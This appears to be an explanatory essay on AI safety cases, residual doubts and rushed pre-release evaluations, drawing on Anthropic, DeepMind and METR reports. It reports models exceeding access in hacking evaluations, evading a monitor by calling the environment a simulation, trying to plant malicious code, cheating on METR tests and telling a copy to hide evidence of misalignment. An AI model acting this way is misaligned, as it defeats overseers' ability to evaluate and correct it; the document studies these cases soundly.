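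New software can also change conditions. On the grid where the certificate had held, Manoharan replaced the usual way of dividing power generation with a controller that minimised cost. The controller kept each line within its normal limits but ignored outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%, and the rate among skipped outages rose to 16.6%, just above the budget. Even without an attack on the grid, the controller cut costs by using up safety margins it wasn't instructed to keep.

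Manoharan's remedy is to run the full calculation on a fresh random sample of the current outages and use the results to reset the threshold. The program then runs the full calculation on every outage above the threshold and skips only the unsampled ones below it. The table shows the results for the largest grid with the new controller.

| Method | Skipped outages that would cause an overload | Share of full calculations run |
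|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the quick estimate rates as safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold based on past data | 67.1% | under 1% |
| Fresh sample and full checks above the threshold | 1.1% | 47% |

The quick estimate was too far off for the safety margin to help. The audited method doesn't need an accurate estimate, because the program runs more full calculations when the estimate is poor. On the grid where the old certificate had narrowly failed, the rate fell to 4.3%, but the program had to run 84% of the calculations.

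The fresh sample makes the transport assumption unnecessary, because it comes from the same set of outages as the ones the program skips. But the guarantee limits only the rate of overloads among skipped outages, with 90% confidence in these experiments, so any individual skipped outage may still be dangerous. Manoharan doesn't offer the guarantee as a substitute for checking every outage where the rules require that.

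The invoice company could do something similar each month by holding the payments that the agent wants to make without a clerk, checking a random sample, and releasing the rest only if the sample has no errors. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of the held payments are wrong, it would need to check 230 without finding an error. A clerk would check every payment that looks risky or is large enough to do serious damage. This works only if the clerks reliably spot errors, and the company has no check as dependable as the full calculation that defined the correct answer for the power grids.

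### Anthropic's search for further incidents

The untested part can also consist of records that nobody has read. In Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with it. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor the partner that built the evaluations had known about the error until the previous week, and that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

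That report was based on a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three incidents. This was conclusive evidence that at least three had occurred, but not that there were only three, because the scan might not have covered every relevant transcript. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the transcripts to scan, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access.

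Anthropic discovered the missing set in August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The earlier list was therefore incomplete, but nobody could tell from one more incident how many others remained. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered the fourth incident, because it wasn't among them.

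Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much stronger evidence that Anthropic hadn't overlooked another large group of similar incidents, but it has gaps. The first scan could miss harmful behaviour that left no sign of internet access, and the conclusion doesn't rule out less serious incidents. The reviewer could also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested one of its regular monitoring systems on the Claude Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the environment as a simulation. Without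 that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, but a similar one could mislead an AI reviewer.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unknown ones. METR (2026) was more cautious about its own evaluations. It wrote in August that after an "initial scan" it "currently" had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

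If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the roughly 472 million unflagged transcripts and found no incidents, they could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% contained one, which would still allow for about 470,000 transcripts with incidents. Planting invented incidents would test the search better. If the search found 59 out of 59, Anthropic could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of incidents like the planted ones.

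## How a safety case can state what was not covered

Anthropic's wider search left some records unread and some kinds of harm undetected, and most safety evaluations leave far larger gaps. Anyone who argues that a system is safe has to address these gaps. In a safety case, they can record what nobody tested and what could happen if the untested part turns out badly.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

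Many safety cases follow a scheme called *claims, arguments, evidence*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the invoice agent won't cause serious losses in the accounts department". Evidence is the material the evaluators have, such as test logs and proofs. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a claim.

The invoice company might split its top claim into three smaller ones: the agent resists hijacking, it rarely makes mistakes of its own, and the payment software limits the damage when the agent fails. The company also has to argue that the agent can't cause serious losses in a way these three claims don't cover. Without this argument, called a *side warrant*, all three claims could be true and the top claim still false.

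In an unfinished evaluation, the gap is often in the side warrant. A case built on the invoice agent's six finished reports may include good evidence for each claim but no explanation of why six reports are enough.

Sometimes the argument linking the evidence to the claim is missing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published framework in which evidence directly supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Test results alone can't establish that claim, so someone also has to argue that the tests would have revealed the risk if it existed.

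### Defeaters and residual doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed *Assurance 2.0*, a stricter method for building and examining safety cases that includes doubts in the case. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support insufficient. For example, "The agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet" would contradict the claim that the agent resists hijacking. "The test mail server strips attachments" would undermine only the support for that claim, because the agent might resist hijacking even though the 400 tests didn't show it.

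A company should look for defeaters while it is building a safety case, and record each one with its outcome. Suppose the company checks the server's logs and finds that all 400 attachments reached the agent. This refutes the defeater, which stays in the case next to the logs so that a reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. If the server had been stripping attachments, the company could remove the defeater by repairing the server and rerunning the tests. An answer can have its own defeater. For example, the server may log attachments before it strips them.

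A defeater still open when the decision is made is a *residual doubt*. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some doubts will remain, but want people to accept each one deliberately, after considering how likely it is and what harm could follow. Their goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains as having no credible doubts left that could change the conclusion. By this standard, the company can leave open whether the agent misreads dates, if the worst result is a late payment. It can't leave the four untested risk areas open in a case for full release, because a bad result in any of them could reverse the decision.

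### Four honest responses to a gap

Suppose the draft case contains the claim "Nobody can trick the invoice agent into paying the wrong account". The evidence is that the agent obeyed none of the hidden instructions in the 400 emailed invoices. The company also expects about 5% of its invoices to come from suppliers' own AI agents, a channel nobody has tested. The claim covers that channel too, and no number of clean tests could show that nobody can trick the agent.

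The company can narrow the claim: "With 95% confidence, attacks by email like those in the test set succeed less than 0.75% of the time." The evidence supports this claim, but the company also has to narrow the deployment. If the agent still accepts invoices from other agents, the safety case doesn't describe the system in use.

A safety case can also make its claim conditional on a stated assumption: "If suppliers' agents can submit invoices only through a form without free text, hidden instructions can reach our agent only by email, where attacks like those tested succeed less than 0.75% of the time." A programmer can check this assumption, and the software can enforce it. The company should also name someone to keep it true and decide what happens if it fails. If the IT department adds a comments box to the form, for instance, a clerk could handle invoices from the form until the evaluators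 have tested the new version. Assuming that suppliers' agents are honest would also make the claim easier to defend, but nobody could check that assumption, and it would exclude the danger the case is supposed to address.

The company may be able to use other evidence to support a different claim that serves the same purpose. It could write, "Whatever instructions the agent receives, the payment software sends money only to accounts that a clerk has approved," if a verification tool can prove this. The claim would hold for every channel, including the untested one, because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. But a hijacked agent could still pay an approved supplier twice, and a clerk could still approve a fraudster's account.

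Finally, the company can record a remaining doubt together with its possible consequences: "The agent obeyed none of the 400 hidden instructions sent by email. Nobody has tested whether it obeys hidden instructions in messages from suppliers' agents. If it did, it could misdirect up to €50,000 a day, its limit, until the weekly reconciliation. The company could lose up to €250,000 over five working days. The finance director accepts this risk until the end of March, when the tests are due."

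Nobody knows how likely such an attack is, but the director knows how much the company could lose and can decide whether to accept that risk. The payment software and the weekly reconciliation limit the loss, but developers of general-purpose models often have nothing comparable. Recording a doubt doesn't make it acceptable if nobody can say how bad the consequences could be.

### How doubts add up

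Each doubt in a list can look harmless. Suppose a safety case depends on eight claims, all of which have to be true, and its authors have a 2% doubt about each. If $d_i$ is the probability that claim $i$ is false, the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of these doubts, so

$$\Pr(\text{all eight true})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{8}d_i = 1-8\times 0.02=0.84$$

The case therefore guarantees only 84% confidence that all eight claims are true. The actual figure depends on how the possible errors are related.

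| How the errors are related | Probability that all eight claims are true |
|---|---|
| At most one claim can be false | 84% |
| The errors are independent | 85.1% |
| Either all the claims are true or all are false | 98% |

The last row would apply if a single mistake could invalidate everything, such as running all the tests on the wrong version of the agent. Guaranteeing 98% without knowing how the errors are related would require reducing the doubt about each claim to 0.25%.

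A 16% doubt about the argument adds at most 16 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because the agent may do no harm even if one of the claims is false. If a false claim could lead to a loss of at most €250,000, the doubts add at most €40,000 to the expected loss. If the loss could reach €1 billion, they could add as much as €160 million.

Claims that back each other up have the opposite effect. If the company is protected as long as either the agent resists hijacking or the payment software blocks the payment, the protection fails only when both claims are false. With a 2% doubt about each claim, the chance that both are false is 0.04% if the errors are independent. If the errors have a common cause, it could be as high as 2%, in which case the second protection would add nothing.

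Nobody can measure the 2% used in these calculations. It is usually an expert's judgement, and writing it as a percentage can make it look like a test result. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments in 2017 and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. The total also depends on how the safety case divides the argument into claims. Merging the eight claims into two and keeping the 2% for each cuts the total doubt from 16% to 4% without any new evidence. The sum includes only doubts that someone has thought of, so a case that leaves out four risk areas can have a lower total than one that lists them.

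These are good reasons not to report the 84% as a measure of safety. But the doubts still add up without the numbers. If eight claims are each "very likely", a conclusion that depends on all of them can be much less likely, and readers can easily miss this when they see only words. The sum of the doubts is more useful as a check. If a decision calls for 99% confidence and nobody would put the doubt about any of the eight claims below 2%, the argument can't guarantee 99%, and refining the estimates won't change that.

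### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much can depend on a single step in the argument. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) would need two abilities to cause severe harm covertly: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the setting it operates in. Based on its tests, DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both claims are true, the model can't cause severe harm in this way.

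Six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months examining the published case with Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield co-wrote their April 2026 paper, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, so it isn't an independent test of his method. Besides raising the objection to behavioural tests described earlier, the reviewers looked for defeaters to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth.

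They found two incidents in which ordinary software changes caused enormous losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both happened without any stealth, through access to a system where one bad change could do great damage and controls that failed to stop it.

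The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's case is about deliberate sabotage, which a model would have to hide. But a model that needs only one harmful change to get through may not have to hide as well as the most skilled human saboteur. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss wasn't severe by that definition, so CrowdStrike is the better example.

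DeepMind's paper had no definition, so they had to supply one. The paper also didn't specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. It didn't make clear whether the case covered the model alone or also the tools and memory attached to it, or whether it covered a person misusing a model that was itself scheming. DeepMind could have closed most of these gaps by narrowing its claim, without running another test.

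The reviewers also worried about how long the case would remain valid. The argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of these because they make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Two researchers tried to weigh DeepMind's evidence using confirmation theory, which measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. They found that it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the results were "not directly useful". This is limited support for using numbers to question a safety case rather than to score it.

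The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and didn't know whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to release the model, so some of the missing material may exist inside the company. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument, and some of its possible defeaters, more explicitly than most public justifications for releasing frontier models do.

### More than tests at release

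Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation without much of the practice behind it. In those industries, engineers work on the case from the design stage until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, change the design and record how each change reduces the risk. Safety cases for frontier AI are mostly arguments, made once a model is ready for release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. The paper points out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing.

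This difference matters most when testing stops early. If the invoice company's whole case consists of release tests, it provides no evidence about the four areas the tests didn't reach. If, after an early hazard analysis, the company had removed the agent's ability to contact other agents, it would have evidence about one of those areas without testing it. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written only at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made.

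Their comparison with aviation is imperfect, because engineers can usually predict what a stronger turbine blade will do, while developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a frontier model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026, similarly says that each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. For that reason, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It still says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

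The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Because they apply during training, they partly address the complaint that AI safety cases start too late. Calling the full safety case an aspiration is also more honest than calling any collection of test reports a safety case, as long as each document states which parts of the argument are still missing.

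### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight main claims. In them, it distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| 2 | The expected harm from known misalignment is low |
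| 3 | Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely |
| 4 | The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low |
| 5 | Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment |
| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
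| 8 | The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low |

The 84% calculation doesn't apply directly here, because some of the claims back each other up. Suppose "very unlikely" in claim 3 means a 5% chance, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe 60% of the time. The risk from unknown pervasive misalignment is at most 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. It is lower if the models also lack the covert abilities to do serious damage, as in claim 1.

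Claim 7 is the side warrant for the whole section, since the other seven claims cover only the dangers that Anthropic thought of. If it is false, the risk can be high even when the other claims are all true. Many safety cases leave this claim unstated, so stating it is an improvement, but it is among the hardest to support.

For claim 3, Anthropic combines four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Individually, these support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to support "very unlikely". They can support that stronger conclusion if they are independent. If each line were four times as likely to appear in a well-aligned model as in a badly misaligned one, together they would reduce the odds of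 misalignment by a factor of 4⁴, or 256. But if all four depended on the same tests and the models could recognise those tests, the factor might be no more than four.

Anthropic lists four limitations:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger.
- The models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.
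- Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

These work as residual doubts because a reader can trace each one to the claims it threatens. Stronger covert capabilities would undermine claim 1. If the model could recognize tests, that would weaken the alignment assessment behind claim 3, and possibly the experience with earlier models. Hidden misalignment that depends on context would undermine claim 4. A sudden change with scale would limit how far the whole argument applies to the next model.

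In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated the misalignment risk from the company's deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August report raised that rating to "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A rating can rise because the models have become more dangerous or because the company is less sure they are safe. A decision-maker needs to know which, because more testing may resolve a doubt but won't by itself remove a known danger.

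*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes similar problems in other parts of Anthropic's report. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, and revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It still rated the risk from AI automating research and development as "low", but with less confidence, because the best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

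### Accepting a conclusion but not the argument for it

METR examined the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They accepted the rating mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

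These judgements are compatible because a catastrophe requires more than misalignment. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, but a misaligned model would have only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.3%, even though misalignment is far from ruled out. If a more capable successor would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when misaligned, the same evidence about alignment gives a risk of 6%. A low rating that depends on weak capabilities therefore can't carry over to a stronger model. This dependence also makes the first of Anthropic's four limitations, that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, the most important one for anyone who agrees with METR's reasoning.

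Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 17%. The rating is probably correct, but mainly because the risk was already likely to be low before the assessment.

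The October review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

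An earlier review is an even clearer example of accepting a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR accepted the claim but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which is the same mistake as counting a verifier's "unknown" as a proof.

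METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so since its release. The strength of that second piece of evidence depends on whether a company that had automated such work would have announced it. Anthropic could have repaired its case by adding this evidence, without changing the conclusion.

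In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted a low rating, for the catastrophic risk from automated research by models as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are also consistent, because an early warning should come before the danger. A company that ignores the warning because the rating is low loses the benefit of having a threshold.

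METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review, and the evidence it saw was sometimes more uncertain than the evidence readers could see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may well be true, but it leaves out the remaining doubt, which matters when the estimate is this close to two.

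According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know where it is missing from the argument. They also know that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the question.

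In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that checking companies' safety claims is the wrong priority for now. In her view, the claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants outside investigators to propose hypotheses about the risks, look for new ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

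Such investigations could find dangers that a company's own list of claims leaves out. But a decision-maker still needs someone to work out how the findings apply to a particular system and use. For example, if an investigator showed that agents can hijack one another through shared documents, the invoice company would have to find out whether its agent can open such documents, and either change its claim or record the doubt.

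## What evaluators reported when testing was cut short

The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spread their work over three months. Outside evaluators usually get between a few days and three weeks to test a frontier model before its release. If that isn't enough time, they have to decide what to report about the work they couldn't finish.

### Days and weeks before release

Some developers publish these periods in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that they issue at release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists them along with dates from evaluators' own reports. An AI model did the research for the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In the table, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and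 Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. The last column converts each period into working days.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing period | Working days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about 1 week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
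| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | under 1 week | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

These cases may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose how long outside evaluators had to test their models. METR's summaries of its tests on two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, don't include the length of the testing period either.

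Citing the Financial Times, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), METR did test it, and METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of automated research.

Evaluation periods are usually compared with the standard in the EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the periods in the table is that long, although the first three evaluations predate the Code. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 business days later, but the evaluation took three weeks.

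The comparison is rough, because the Code's 20 days include designing or adapting the tests, debugging them and analysing the results. AISI's three working days on Opus 4.6 were for testing, and its staff may have prepared beforehand. The Code also gives 20 days as an example of adequate time, not a fixed minimum. According to Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers who sign the Code must have qualified outsiders assess a model unless they have already shown it to be comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume companies following the Code comply with the EU's AI Act. A three-day test by one institute doesn't prove that a developer broke the Code, since another evaluator may have had longer.

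### Three outside tests of Claude Opus 4.6

AISI used its three days to test whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. AISI found no instances of sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models.

AISI noted that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI had tried a limited number of scenarios and tested no other route to harm. Its published summary doesn't include the number of sabotage tests, so readers can't calculate even the usual upper bound on the sabotage rate when no sabotage is observed.

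AISI also found that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use. When asked, it recognised a single interaction as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 15% and 12.5% for the earlier models. As with the invoice agent's hijacking tests, this weakens the clean record by an unknown amount. It would weaken the record most if the model mainly recognised the tests most likely to elicit sabotage.

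Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other signs of misalignment, decided differently about the same model. It received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it was being evaluated. Apollo expected to need substantial new experiments to learn much about the model's alignment, and these would take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence either way.

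The tests did provide a little evidence against the possibility that the model misbehaves even when it knows people are watching. But Apollo was looking for misalignment that a model might hide, and a model hiding it would probably have behaved well in these tests too. AISI reported that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, so Apollo's difficulty may have depended on its scenarios or the model version it received.

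CAISI had a week to examine the model's hacking abilities. It tried hundreds of challenges and also tested how well the model could help human experts. The work uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software.

Anthropic's own evaluators were also short of time. They left out three of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public test of hacking skills, partly because of timing. This hardly affects the result, since Opus 4.6 solved all the challenges they did run when given 30 attempts at each. More seriously, the evaluators used the model itself to debug its evaluation software and analyse results under time pressure. A misaligned model could have used this to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was not significant, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because some of the evidence came from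 an evaluation that the model had helped to run.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the model on 12 March, five weeks after the release.

### No upper bound for Claude Mythos 5

METR often summarises a model's abilities by its *50% time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Of two models OpenAI released, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. For the other, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

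In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by running it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. If the model had failed nearly all of them, METR could have concluded that its abilities were below the level those tasks require. Instead, it solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. It sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But METR couldn't put an upper bound on its abilities without developing more hard tasks.

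METR still judged Mythos 5 "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement, and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic supported this. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

In the model's system card, Anthropic described METR's testing as consistent with its own conclusion that the model was on trend and well below the company's human engineers in automated research. This is accurate, but it omits that METR's tests set no upper bound and so were also consistent with a model somewhat above the trend. A reader who sees only the word "consistent" could easily think that METR had ruled this out.

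Anthropic released the model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the general version, which had extra safeguards. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, access to both ended on 12 June after a US export-control directive. Anthropic later made Mythos 5 available to selected US organisations.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Later that month, METR had trouble evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. In one task, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

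| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The first row uses METR's standard method, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate its abilities, while counting them all as successes can overestimate them. As with a verifier's timeouts, the two treatments give a lower and an upper estimate, but here the upper one is more than 20 times the lower. Undetected cheating could make even the lower estimate too high.

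METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI, which METR hadn't produced itself, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence here because the main worry is a model that departs from it.

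METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach "Critical", the highest level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published with the release in July, places the model below "High", the next level down. METR's conclusion doesn't confirm that stronger claim, because a model could reach "High" without reaching "Critical".

The evaluation focused on capabilities and left largely open whether the model was aligned. METR knew of some bad behaviour, including cases from OpenAI in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. If a later model showed far fewer problems, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide them. METR wrote that a traditional test before release can't settle whether a model has fewer problems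 or has learned to hide them, because answering that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

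### What more time would provide

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue for giving evaluators more time, information and access. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, find errors in them and run them again. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one the model doesn't have.

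Ticong describes cybersecurity tests by AISI that show the value of more runs. AISI recorded unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. If each run had the same chance of such an action, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing none, and one who stopped after 30 would have had an 8% chance.

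More days with the model would not have helped equally in every case.

| Evaluation | What was missing | Likely benefit of more days |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Opus 4.6 | More scenarios and other routes to harm | Large, since it could add tests |
| Apollo on Opus 4.6 | Tests that the model doesn't recognise | Large only if Apollo could develop such tests in time |
| METR on Mythos 5 | Harder tasks and more information | Small until METR had both |
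| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks without exploitable flaws | Small if METR repeated the same tasks |

Evaluators can prepare some of the missing material before they receive a model. If METR had another 50 hard tasks ready, it could learn more in one week than in four weeks with the old ones, without delaying the release. Information from the developer can also save time. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" in the GPT-5 evaluation made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

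Charnock and colleagues discuss the problems that longer access creates for developers, including leaks of trade secrets, misuse of versions without safeguards and the need for staff to supervise evaluators. They think developers can limit these problems with secure interfaces, temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person, as companies in other industries do. That seems plausible for leaks and staffing, but none of these measures shortens the wait before release. A delay also makes users wait for any benefits of the new model, including any better safeguards.

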